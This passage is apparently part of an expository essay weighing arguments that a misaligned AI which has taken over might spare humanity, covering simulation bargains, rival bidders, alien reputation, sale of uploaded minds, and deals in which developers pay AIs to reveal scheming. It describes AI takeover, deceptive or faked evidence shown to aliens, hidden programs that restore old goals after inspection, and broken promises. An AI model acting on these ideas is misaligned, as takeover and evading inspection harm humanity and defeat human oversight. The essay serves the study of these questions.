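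Rivals that don't want Earth can still increase what humans must offer to save it. Suppose so many of them want planets in our branch that the AI can trade each one for five elsewhere. Every galaxy the AI loses by delaying its expansion is then worth five times as much to it, so humans have to offer five times as much to make up for the delay. If humans and AIs win equally often, the one part in ten million that Matolcsi thought people could raise is 500 times what the AI loses from a year's delay by Ord's figures, so competition would have to make planets in our branch 500 times as valuable to defeat that offer. If aliens are also expanding and the AI loses one part in 100 million from the delay, a tenfold increase would be enough.

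### Simulators with other demands

Matolcsi listed rival simulators among the ways his scheme could fail. An AI might think of so many reasons for somebody to simulate its world that it couldn't tell what the simulators wanted. It might then ignore them all, or obey the ones that seemed most likely, which might not be friendly to humans. He thought this unlikely, because he doubted that many other explanations would be as plausible as a successful humanity simulating its own past.

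A commenter thought the objection shouldn't apply to an AI with roughly linear returns that takes account of benefits it doesn't cause. Such an AI can add up what everyone would give it for each way of treating its makers, without having to guess who is simulating it, and spare them if it would gain more than it gives up.

The same commenter expected more competition over AIs that respond to simulations the way a causal reasoner does. If humans could get large concessions from such an AI by simulating it, so could everybody else, and rival offers would raise the amount each bidder had to give for a concession until nobody got a good deal. Humans might do better to trade with whoever ended up with the AI's resources.

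### Crows and crocodiles

Other animals might have built a civilization on Earth if history had gone differently. One commenter argued that if an AI should spare humans to please possible simulators, then humans should avoid gravely offending the "Corvid-god", a superintelligence built by the descendants of crows. The commenter said the same of whales, elephants and Neanderthals. Someone replied that humans could consider what the crows' descendants want once humans are ready to run simulations. The commenter answered that anyone who thinks such agreements are already possible should stop being cruel to crows now.

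A defender of the bargain doubted that crows had many such patrons. Humans are unlikely to simulate worlds where crows built an industrial civilization and primates never got beyond baboons, and then reward the crows for treating the baboons well. People today don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, though baboons are much closer relatives, and the descendants of crows would probably feel the same about ordinary crows. But humans who survive the arrival of superintelligence may include people who remember fearing that an AI would kill their families.

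Another commenter used crocodiles to show how a rival could have far more measure than humanity. In the example, the crocodile line had a 20% chance in the Triassic period, over 200 million years ago, of eventually producing an AI aligned with its own values, while humans do so in only 0.01% of the worlds that follow. The crocodiles' descendants would then have 2,000 times the measure of successful humans. If they devoted a millionth of their resources to influencing AIs like ours, humans would have to devote 0.2% of theirs to match them. The commenter feared that a young AI would notice this and commit itself to finding out what the dominant group wanted. An AI on Earth can study humans much more easily than it can study a crocodile civilization that never arose here, but the commenter wasn't sure that this would protect humanity.

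Still, humans would lose to a richer bidder only if it wanted something incompatible with their survival, such as an Earth ruled by crocodiles. If the crocodiles' descendants only wanted the AI to treat crocodiles well, the AI could leave Earth to humans, look after the crocodiles, and collect both payments.

### Buyers who want the people

Some aliens might want humans for purposes that humans would hate. Greenblatt mentioned aliens who would give a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the original civilization, though he doubted they would win the bidding. Soares thought there were probably many aliens who would buy human minds "for alien reasons", including some who would reshape people into the kind of creature they preferred. A commenter on his 2022 post warned that kind aliens may not be the only ones trying to influence what happens to human bodies and minds.

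Greenblatt also pointed out that an uploaded mind, meaning a person's brain recorded and run on a computer, can go to more than one buyer. Once an AI has scanned someone's brain, it can copy the scan using almost no resources, whereas a planet can't be both a home for humans and a heap of staples. He estimated that eventually running everyone's uploads would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, which by Ord's highest estimate is less than a hundredth of one star, but saving people in the first place takes much more.

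Because uploads can be copied, buyers don't need to outbid each other. If humans offer ten planets for the uploads and aliens offer 5,000, the AI can sell to both and collect 5,010. Several small offers can also add up to enough for a rescue. If saving the people costs the AI 100 planets and ten buyers offer 15 each, no single offer covers the cost, but together they give the AI a profit of 50 planets.

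But the humans' payment doesn't stop the AI from selling another copy to the ritualists. To prevent that sale, humans would have to outbid the ritualists, as in the original auction. People who care only that some version of them lives well may accept the sale, but anyone horrified by what might happen to the other copies won't.

Friendly bidders can also pool their offers for Earth, because they all want the AI to do the same thing with it. If surviving humans, kind aliens and an insurance pool would each give 400 planets to have people left alone, together they can beat a rival who would give 1,000. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public goods" for things that people value no matter who pays for them. In its stylized example, people each get 1 unit of value if they spend their resources on simulations of themselves, and 1,000 if they agree to fund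 something they all care about.

### From separate bids to shared norms

With so many bidders, agreeing on general rules might be more efficient than negotiating separate deals. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* describes two AIs that meet halfway between their galaxies, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. A war would waste resources and might destroy either of them, so they could agree to pursue a mixture of both goals.

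In the blogger Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), such an agreement protects the weak. A new superintelligence doesn't know whether a stronger one has already arisen in another star system but hasn't reached it yet. The possible superintelligences therefore agree, without communicating, that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values so long as this isn't too inconvenient. Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), published on April Fools' Day, extends the idea to a single moral law shared across the multiverse. Heinen (2022) rejects the argument, holding that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations it relies on are perfect or imperfect.

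The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks simulations are unnecessary. He argues that a civilization should work out what distant civilizations broadly value, because many of them will then reward it simultaneously. Civilizations could also settle on norms and refuse some kinds of trade to promote those norms.

Critch uses a result called Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning need not be circular. Let *x* be the statement "everyone follows the norm". Suppose the parties will all follow the norm if they can prove the conditional "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". A proof of *x* would also prove this conditional, since a conditional with a true conclusion is true. The parties would then follow the norm, making *x* true. These steps prove the conditional, so the parties all follow the norm. The lemma doesn't show that a misaligned AI would adopt this policy.

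Critch's main candidates for such norms concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a household's fence or a country's border. Under these norms, others should get consent before crossing a boundary, and aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. He also expects few norms that tell a species not to exist, because most existing species want to continue existing. An AI that dismantled its makers' planet would violate such norms. But Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them, and he says they aren't enough to save humanity from extinction.

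One reader of his argument worried that a civilization that knew it was the strongest would have little reason to cooperate, while a weak one would gladly do so to avoid being crushed. Doubt about who is strongest gives strong civilizations some reason to cooperate, as in Alexander's story, but the reader still expected the norms of powerful beings to count for more.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) leaves open how much each party would count. Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilizations, simulators or gods. They might be united, indifferent to one another or in conflict. They might also care what happens in places they don't control, and influence an AI there in the same way as those offering the bargain. Bostrom lists several ways they might share out votes. Billions of humans would easily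 outvote a single AI that had taken over their world if each person had one vote, but they would hardly count if there were one vote per unit of energy.

Bostrom argues that humans should build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms, but the host might not always side with humans against a misaligned AI. He thinks human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources for competing goals, the host may prefer that humans solve alignment. But if nearly all alignment failures produce AIs with the same goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, the host may prefer that humans fail too.

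*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from March 2026, sets out the assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. Other advanced civilizations must exist, be rational in some useful sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the wider cosmos. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Even if each of these six assumptions had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about one in four. The existence of a norm that protects an AI's makers would be a further assumption.

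The essay calls coordination without contact the most speculative way for norms to form, because very different civilizations may be unable to model one another. Many may not try, since they might be hiding from potential enemies, uninterested in the outside world, or asleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. The essay also distinguishes norms, which last because many parties expect one another to comply, from rules that the strong can impose while giving up almost nothing. Humans who have lost control of their world can't enforce a norm against the AI that took it, so they would depend on distant parties to reward its restraint.

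Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, considers what such parties might agree on. He asks which moral verdict a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if they were all trying to give the same answer, using only what they know about the pressures that shape successful civilizations. One of his examples is whether stealing is good or bad. A commenter objected that theft is an obvious moral question for humans but may not be for other civilizations, which might be trying to coordinate on different questions. Similarly, most distant civilizations may never consider how to treat the makers of a misaligned AI.

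## Reputation and trade with aliens met later

An AI that spreads through space may meet other civilizations directly. Those civilizations might treat it better or worse depending on how it treated humans, or they might want to buy whatever it had kept of humanity. Either possibility could give an AI a reason to preserve humans even if it reasons causally and cares nothing about other branches.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* bases its case about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model. In this model, civilizations that expand quickly are rare and started recently, so the light from their expansion hasn't reached Earth yet. If humanity is early, other civilizations will probably appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. An AI that can't rule out such aliens may spare humans as a hedge, so the argument can work even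 if the aliens don't exist.

### Changing goals to win trust

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argue that an AI may change its own goals so that others will trust it. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They think the thesis can fail because a smarter AI would see more reasons to change its goals.

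An AI would normally protect its goals. If a paperclip maximizer considered switching to thumbtacks, it would ask which goal led to more paperclips, and keep the one it had. But suppose someone with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the AI values unless it changes its goals. The scanner would reveal any pretense, so the AI does best, even by its old goals, if it really changes them.

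The AI also has a more peaceful reason to change its goals, which is to make its promises believable. Suppose Alice's help is worth 10 units to the AI, and it promises her a reward that would use up 3. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking its word, she helps, and the AI ends up 7 units ahead, measured by its old goals. Once everyone knows that AIs can do this, an AI that doesn't will look dishonest, because it has passed up a way to show that it would keep its word.

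Two AIs that meet can go further and adopt part of each other's goals. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer might each give half weight to both objects, so neither would have much reason to betray the other. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximizer first gives weight to its programmers' wishes and to human flourishing because people can still switch it off. It later meets alien AIs, and most of them blend their goals until almost every power in the universe cares a little about paperclips and human welfare.

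This can happen only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least some of its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström accept that an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe probably wouldn't change its goals. It would change them somewhat if it had a few rivals, and it might give up nearly everything it originally wanted in a crowded universe where the slightest weakness meant death.

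Several ways have been suggested for others to learn an AI's goals. It might show them its code, or both sides might agree on a program that would read the code and report only the goals. Its actions would also reveal what it wanted, especially once it spanned light years and had trouble coordinating a pretence. An AI that expected to meet its equals might therefore see its treatment of life on Earth as a useful signal to them. However, an AI could get around inspection by hiding a program that later restored its old goals.

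### Why aliens would look at humans at all

The human-friendly change in the story happens because humans could switch the AI off. Aliens would have more use for an AI that cared about aliens. A critic of open letters to future AIs made this objection, arguing that an AI could cooperate with a superintelligent trading partner without being kind to humans who offer nothing. The critic also asked why an AI would preserve a whole species if it could prove its good faith cryptographically for a fraction of a joule.

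An AI's history is also of little use to aliens who can read its goals. Aliens who can't must rely on that history, but it is a poor guide because the AI can rewrite its goals before they meet. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström answer that others could partly predict such changes, because the AI would make them to influence how others treat it. That may help aliens guess what the AI wants now, but it doesn't make the AI's ancient treatment of humans any more relevant.

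Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* replies that an AI meeting a stranger of unknown strength might not dare to let its mind be inspected, because that could expose weaknesses, and might not believe what the stranger showed it. Flourishing humans would be evidence of restraint that outsiders could see without any AI having to expose its mind.

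However, the signal means little unless the AI gives up a lot to send it. A billionaire who gives away a few dollars proves very little. Giving humans far more than bare survival would send a stronger signal, but the AI would also have more to gain by cheating.

### What aliens could find out

Suppose the nearest aliens are 100 million light years away, and they and the AI set out towards each other at the same time at 99% of the speed of light. They meet after about 50.5 million years, halfway between their homes. The light that reaches them there left Earth about 500,000 years after the AI's ships did. In principle, the aliens could see whether the AI had taken the planet apart in its first half million years. They would find it much harder to see whether people there were alive and free, and the AI would control all the space between them and Earth.

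*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a 2023 letter that the same three researchers wrote with Alexander Miller, asks a future AI to spare humanity and mentions another source of evidence about whether it did. If aliens have picked up Earth's radio signals or are already watching, they might be able to tell surviving humans from ones the AI had recently recreated. The AI then couldn't fool them by killing everyone and growing new "ambassadors" when it needed them.

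The critic described a bolder fraud in which the AI meets a kind, octopus-like species, hides its real past, and presents them with a tentacled species that it has grown and passes off as its makers. A defender of such letters replied that the octopuses might have heard from Earth long before, since the AI's ships can't overtake radio waves. But those broadcasts would show only that humans had existed. After a takeover, the AI would control what Earth transmitted and could keep sending human-sounding programmes indefinitely.

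The AI might also keep real humans miserable and make them look happy. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* quotes a friend of its author who pictured people "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". If faking is easy, aliens will stop asking for evidence, and the AI will have no reason to provide any. The essay has no strong answer to this, but notes that an AI that really had preserved its makers would have reason to welcome inspectors and build lasting records.

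*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (November 2025) proposes that humans contact possible witnesses now. Humans would use radio telescopes to warn distant civilizations against running any code sent from Earth. They would also ask those civilizations to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promise to do the same for AIs the aliens had made. The preferred targets are stars in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, partly because an AI would have to wait some 5 million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody was there.

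One commenter objected that such a signal would take far too much energy. Another argued that old civilizations with probes everywhere would know about Earth anyway. A supporter answered that the message was meant for the AI, much as someone about to be murdered might shout the killer's name out of an open window without knowing whether the police were outside. But an AI could work out whether anyone in Andromeda was likely to detect the broadcast.

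### Whether they would care

Even aliens who knew everything the AI had done to humanity might not hold it against the AI. Humans who launched an AI without understanding it would be like Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it. Soares sees nothing especially virtuous in cooperating with such a rock, and thinks the way to avoid exploitation is to stop being one. Aliens who could read the AI's mind wouldn't be in the humans' position, so they would have little reason to take the humans' fate as a warning. If many species launch AIs blindly, AIs have a lot to gain by exploiting them, and Soares would be surprised if other superintelligences refused to deal with an AI for doing so.

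Soares adds that friendly aliens can influence the AI only as far as they are willing to pay in paperclips. He was discussing an AI that might hand over half the universe, and doubted that all the aliens together would make up such a loss. But Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which lists trade with aliens as one reason an AI might keep humans alive, estimates that the AI would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by preserving only Earth. On that estimate, aliens would have to pay less than one part in 500 million of what Soares had in mind. His argument about how much aliens can pay is then much weaker, but his doubts about why they would want to pay still apply.

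The 2023 letter offers possible motives. The aliens might be living creatures who distrust an AI that wiped out other living creatures. They might be distant relatives of humans, if life began on one planet and spread to several. The letter also suggests that an AI should fear that its own colonies' goals might drift from its own, and should therefore set an example by not killing its own creators.

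*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that humans might matter to powerful AIs about as much as honey bees have mattered to humans. Governments sometimes quarrel over animals, as Australia and Japan have over whaling, but these quarrels rarely decide how they treat each other. The critic of open letters also asked why anyone should expect kind aliens to outnumber sadistic ones.

### A reward millions of years away

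A patient AI wouldn't mind waiting 50 million years for a reward, but an AI that discounts the future by even one part in a million per year would value that reward at almost nothing. However, the less patient AI would also care little about galaxies that take millions of years to reach.

The bigger problem for a patient AI with linear returns is that it won't own much when it meets aliens if they are close. By Ord's figures, it loses about three galaxies by delaying a year if it has the reachable universe to itself. If aliens are 100 million light years away in every direction, it gets only about 450 galaxies before it meets them, so there is little for a good reputation to improve.

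One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave a young AI a 10% chance of meeting aliens and, if it did, a 10% chance that having spared humans would make a difference. Using those guesses, the table shows how much a good reputation would have to be worth to justify sparing humans, as a share of what the AI owns when it meets the aliens. Greenblatt thought keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month.

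| Distance to nearest aliens | Earliest meeting | Galaxies the AI owns by then | Benefit needed after a year's delay | Benefit needed after a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million light years | 50 million years | 450 | 60% | 5% |
| 1 billion light years | 500 million years | 450,000 | 1 part in 1,600 | 1 part in 20,000 |
| 10 billion light years | More than 5 billion years | 450 million | 1 part in 1.6 million | 1 part in 20 million |

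Nearby aliens would have to be ready to ruin the AI, or at least do a great deal for it, to outweigh a year's delay. More distant aliens could do so with modest favours, but they would have more trouble finding out what happened on Earth.

The benefits of a good reputation with aliens could not easily make up for a threat to the AI's power. If sparing humans added a one-in-a-million risk of losing control, the AI would lose about 14,000 galaxies on average. Even if a good reputation doubled its territory when it met aliens a billion light years away, it would gain only about 4,500 galaxies on average. Reputation might therefore protect humans once the AI believes its power is secure, but it gives the AI much less reason for restraint during the takeover.

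A reader of the 2023 letter, answering as an AI that wanted only "squiggles", said it would probably keep humans around while it was unsure whether they were useful, since doing so would take few resources. But its first priority would be to work out the best strategy, so humans shouldn't expect its uncertainty to protect them for long.

### Selling stored minds

Soares thinks a paperclip maximizer might also scan people's brains and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. Kind buyers might then run the scans and give those people a small part of their own territory, as humans might do for a species whose AI had destroyed it. He does not count this as humanity trading with the AI. Humans would have lost their part of the universe and died, or at least gone through what most people would call death, and would then depend on the aliens' competence and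 compassion.

Aliens don't need to judge the AI's character to buy from it, as long as they want what it is selling. Preparing for a sale also takes fewer resources. Greenblatt guessed that keeping humans only as uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, compared with less than a billionth for preserving Earth. By Ord's figures, a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days, or to between one billion and 100 billion stars.

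The low price weakens the hope that the AI will leave people alone, because an AI interested only in a future sale has no reason to keep cities running once it has the scans. The critic of open letters also noted that "aliens might want it" is a reason to preserve anything. An AI that acted on this reason might store humans along with beetles, songs and rocks, then use the planet for something else.

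### One star, then another

Soares came to think that the whole multiverse bargain reduces to a sale of this kind. In the debate under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he gave the example of aliens secretly testing a misaligned AI in their own region. If the AI gave its makers one star, the aliens would appear and give it two. He then pointed out that the aliens could instead approach the AI openly, buy its makers for one star, and give the makers a second star to live around.

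| | Aliens | AI | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide, then pay two stars for good conduct | Lose 2 | Gives 1, receives 2 | Gain 1 |
| Buy the makers openly, then house them | Lose 2 | Receives 1 | Gain 1 |

Everyone ends up with the same number of stars either way. The open sale works only if the AI expects such buyers, because otherwise it won't have kept copies of its makers to sell. The single star is only an illustration, since Greenblatt estimates that the AI might have to give up billions of stars even to store uploads.

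Trading with aliens in the same universe avoids much of what makes trade across universes difficult. The aliens can ask the AI what it wants instead of having to guess, and they don't need to predict the AI. The AI doesn't need to care about other universes. Soares argued in 2022 that anyone hoping trade will save humanity should picture this kind of sale, because bargaining across universes adds a step that easily confuses people and doesn't add much hope.

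He also thinks that picturing a sale gives people a better sense of who the buyers would be, because an agreement suggests partners who owe humanity something, while customers may have any motive. He expects buyers acting on a whim to matter at least as much as those honouring a contract, and thinks sales to nearby aliens would affect what people experience far more than an insurance pool would. Some buyers might be generous, but he expects the result to be "weird rather than nice", since humans would have no say in who bought them or why.

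Matolcsi still wanted to keep simulations in the plan, because an AI that had kept humans only to sell them to aliens could dispose of them if it found no friendly aliens anywhere in its reachable universe. If the AI knew that civilizations also simulated invented worlds, finding no aliens would not prove that nobody would reward it, since it might be in a simulation whose creators were hiding from it.

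## Human promises to treat misaligned AIs well

The argument that an AI would keep humans alive to sell them to aliens depends on buyers existing somewhere, while a related argument depends on how humans treat misaligned AIs. If humans keep control of their world, they will probably have some failed AIs, such as models that developers caught scheming and switched off. Humans could treat these AIs generously by giving them some of what they wanted. An AI that took over would face the same choice about its makers, and it would have reason to be generous if it reasons as those humans do or can predict what they do.

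### Two winners and two losers

Suppose an AI escapes in half of all branches, and its developers catch it and store it on a disk in the other half. The humans who caught it later fill ten planets with whatever it wants, and in the branches where it escapes, it leaves humans one planet. As in the toy case, an AI with linear returns gains 4.5 planets on average. But these humans don't have to guess what a distant AI wants, because they have the AI itself on disk. They can also study it to judge whether it would have spared them.

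They have this advantage only if their branch split off after training had fixed the AI's goals. Soares expects survivors to be rarest in branches that split off this late. Humans whose history split off fifty years earlier may be far more common, but they would have built different AIs and would have to guess again.

In ordinary trade, each side can withhold its part until the other delivers. Winners in different branches can't do this, so reciprocity requires either each side to predict the other accurately or both to reason so similarly that each side's choice is evidence of the other's.

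### Exchanging worlds

Christiano explored a version of this idea in a 2018 essay, though his question was which unaligned AIs humans could be content to leave in charge. He called an AI a good successor if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* is a later response to the essay.

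He gave the example, which he admitted was implausible, of a simulated Earth whose operators rerun evolution until a civilization appears. When that civilization is slightly less mature than their own, the operators show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world but a simulated counterpart would receive another civilization's, and none would have to accept the 10% risk of extinction.

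However, selfish civilizations could keep their own worlds and receive others too. Suppose a share *q* of civilizations hand over their worlds to recipients chosen at random, and the rest take the gamble. Generous civilizations then average *q* worlds each, and selfish ones average 0.9 + *q*. If half are generous, the generous average 0.5 worlds and the selfish 1.4.

Christiano proposes fixing this by testing the simulated civilization and handing over control only if it would do the same for another. Generous civilizations then average one world each and selfish ones 0.9, whatever the value of *q*. If only one civilization in ten passes the test, the operators need about ten times as many simulations. A commenter added that the recipient must be selective too, because giving control to a civilization that would give it to anyone is no better than choosing at random.

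A causal reasoner might also be generous, because it could be inside one of these tests. Suppose a simulated civilization receives a real world if it is generous and nothing otherwise, and that it cares only about its own fate. By Christiano's odds, it should be generous if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 47%.

Matolcsi briefly applied a similar idea to present-day AIs in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humans are in a simulation, the descendants of AIs may be running it, and they might care how humans treat their "younger brothers". He suggested that humans should perhaps be especially nice to young AIs, but this changed little for him because he already thought people have obligations to what they create.

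Christiano stressed that his argument uses decision theory to guide human conduct, not to constrain an AI. The argument works best for a civilization that evolved much as ours did, whereas training may produce a very different kind of mind. He guessed that good successors could recover 25% of the value humans would lose by building an unaligned AI, but said more thought could move that figure to 0% or above 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, which would leave humans free to decide later.

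### Whether humans and AIs reason alike

If neither side can predict the other, the argument depends on how strongly their choices correlate. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* explains that under both evidential and functional decision theory, an agent has reason to cooperate with a copy of itself because the two are similar. A human and a paperclip maximizer may be too different for either theory to recommend cooperation.

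In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden says that human choices are probably weaker evidence about what distant misaligned AIs will do than about what evolved aliens will do, because AIs have minds less similar to humans' and face less similar decisions. He is unsure whether evidential cooperation gives humans any reason to care about such AIs' goals, and he would be surprised if those goals deserved more than half the weight of one's own.

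In Finnveden's account, the influence of a cooperative act is proportional to the number of agents it concerns, weighted by their power, times the average correlation with them. Large numbers can therefore make up for a weak correlation, but not for the absence of one. Greenblatt conservatively guesses that AIs control 99% of all resources and evolved life 1%. In that case, AIs matter as much as evolved life if human choices are 1/99 as strongly correlated with the choices of AIs as with those of evolved life.

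*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) sketches a model in which agents may correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, a human's generosity is mainly evidence that other humans are generous. However, humans deciding what to do with a captured AI have something in common with an AI deciding what to do with its makers, since both must decide how a winner should treat a loser.

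Center on Long-Term Risk's *Superintelligent AIs* raises another difficulty, which is that a superintelligence may know human behavior in such detail that it doesn't need to cooperate to make human cooperation more likely. The reply is that a rational agent should commit itself before learning such things, but this again works only if the AI considers its policy early or is updateless.

Even a cooperative AI might not spare humans. Finnveden points out that cooperation would lead it to do so only if someone far away wants civilizations like ours to survive more than they want other things the AI could do with the same resources. If distant AIs would all prefer more paperclips, correlation gives the AI a reason to make paperclips.

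### Paying an AI that hasn't won

Much recent writing about cooperation with AIs concerns a different arrangement, in which humans reward an AI that is still under their control for actions such as revealing its real aims, working honestly on safety research, or no longer hiding what it can do. This is a causal deal because the AI's actions lead humans in the same world to reward it.

| | Reciprocity across branches | Deal with a present AI |
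|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Spares humans after taking over | Helps humans while they are in control |
| Who receives the payment | A version of the AI that lost | The AI that helped, or whoever it names |
| Does it work on a causal reasoner? | Only if it suspects a simulation | Yes |
| Whose word is in doubt? | Both sides' | Mainly the humans' |

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* explains why it would be hard to use such deals to stop a strong AI from attempting a takeover. Suppose humans offer half of all future resources, there is a 50% chance that they follow through, and the AI discounts the offer by another half because it can't be sure the offer is real. An AI with linear returns to resources would value the offer at 12.5% of the universe. That might prevent an attempt with a 10% chance of success, but humans would be giving up a great deal.

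Deals with misaligned AIs look more promising when the AIs want different things. Suppose ten AIs would split the universe equally after a joint takeover with a 10% chance of success. Each then expects 1% of the universe. An AI that expects to receive only a quarter of what humans promise should report the plot if they promise it a little over 4%, and one informer may be enough to stop the takeover.

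The notes also propose a "no regret" rule. If an AI helps without negotiating first, its developers would later pay it enough that it wouldn't regret helping. Matolcsi's rule for AIs that let training correct them has a similar purpose. A rough estimate in the notes suggests that promising 10% of an AI company's equity for such payments could lower takeover risk by about 1% of its current level.

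### What developers have tried

Researchers have already made small deals with an AI model. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some versions of the experiment offered up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. When offered a deal, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass Claude's objections on to Fish, so the experiment gives little evidence that payment itself changed the model's behaviour.

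Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) recommended storing enough information about the most advanced AIs to reconstruct them later. In 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them, a practice that *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* compares to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. One model asked for more support for users attached to a departing model, and Anthropic added a section on this to its help pages.

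Stored weights would let later humans reward an AI that had earned it. But the commitment to store released models doesn't meet Matolcsi's rule, because those models have already been through the training that may have changed their values. Storage alone may not satisfy an AI with a task to finish, since, as one commenter pointed out, it can't fetch the coffee while "preserved in a vault".

Trust is harder to establish, because developers routinely deceive models in safety tests. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that AIs will be wary of offers because developers have a special incentive to trick them into revealing misalignment. Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose marking genuine offers with a credible tag and compensating AIs that developers have deceived in a safety test. A similar idea is to use a password that confirms developers are being honest. One commenter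 on that idea noted that a model would sometimes ask for the password and its developers would have to refuse.

Such offers could backfire. A promise of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might teach a model to scheme and keep the evidence. *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* objects to Anthropic's telling Claude that its moral status is an open question. It argues that this amounts to telling Claude it may be selfish and misaligned, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

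### Evidence about later humans

A misaligned AI that has taken over will never see how successful humans in other branches treat their AIs. It can study only the humans who built it, their promises, and whether they kept them. *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* (February 2026) suggests that a superintelligence may expect to be treated as weaker models were, so humans should find out what current models want and provide it where doing so takes almost no resources.

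An AI also has reasons to expect a reward even if nobody promises one. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* estimates that at least one human in a thousand would want to reward an AI that had helped prevent a takeover, and would give at least a thousandth of their resources. If people share resources fairly evenly, that is a millionth of the universe. The notes' guess is that a strong promise might raise the probability of a reward by only about ten percentage points, because a reward seems likely anyway. A promise could help, for example, by making sure the company keeps the weights, without which nobody could find the AI to reward it.

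Humans who reward an AI out of gratitude would be repaying it for helping them win. An AI that would merely have spared them had it won gave them no help in the branch where they won. Rewarding that AI requires an updateless attitude, like that of someone who hands over $100 after losing a coin toss because being willing to do so would have earned them more had they won. Gratitude is poor evidence that humans have this attitude. It is also uncertain whether a promise binds a later self, and the humans who succeed may not resemble the ones who failed.

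Around 2024, some users got more thorough answers from ChatGPT by promising it $2,000 they never intended to pay. An AI trained on accounts of such tricks has some reason to think humans make promises to AIs only to get what they want.

### Generosity that comes regardless

If humans in the other branch give the AI ten planets whatever it does, the AI averages ½*N* + 5 planets by taking everything in its own branch, and half a planet less if it spares Earth. Like the rock that always cooperates, these humans give the AI no reason to cooperate in return. Storing every released model has the same weakness as an incentive, because a model stays stored whether or not it would spare anyone.

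Unconditional generosity can also give an AI more reason to attempt a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, not attempting one is worth 10, and getting caught is worth 0. The AI should try only if its chance of success is above 10%. If humans treat a captured AI so well that getting caught is also worth 10, the AI loses nothing by failing and should try at any chance above zero.

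*AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* proposes rewarding an AI that had a chance to take over and gave it up. The essay imagines choosing for humanity between keeping the solar system and a dozen more stars for certain, and a gamble that wins the universe or ends in extinction. Its author might refuse the gamble even with a 50% chance of winning, because the value of more stars grows roughly logarithmically, so the first few matter most. An AI with similar preferences might decline a risky takeover in return for a modest reward. An AI that valued every additional star equally would gamble even if its chance of winning were about one in a billion trillion, so modest rewards wouldn't stop it.

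Humans may still have moral reasons to be generous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that they should be "nicer than Clippy", a hypothetical AI that only wants to make paperclips, by giving some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it. He imagines law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them, and whom a tolerant society would leave alone. He thinks humans should help agents with different values when it takes few resources, and shouldn't enslave them, but he doesn't claim that misaligned AIs would be as peaceful as these collectors.

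Humans can combine unconditional kindness with conditional rewards. In Matolcsi's scheme, even a misbehaving AI receives a server. This gives it no reason to spare humans, but it makes the promise of planets more believable, because people who look after AIs that earned nothing seem likely to reward those that kept their side of the deal.

### Why an AI might not return the favour

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal between humans and an AI they could still shut down. The humans let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises them a significant fraction of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break its promise.

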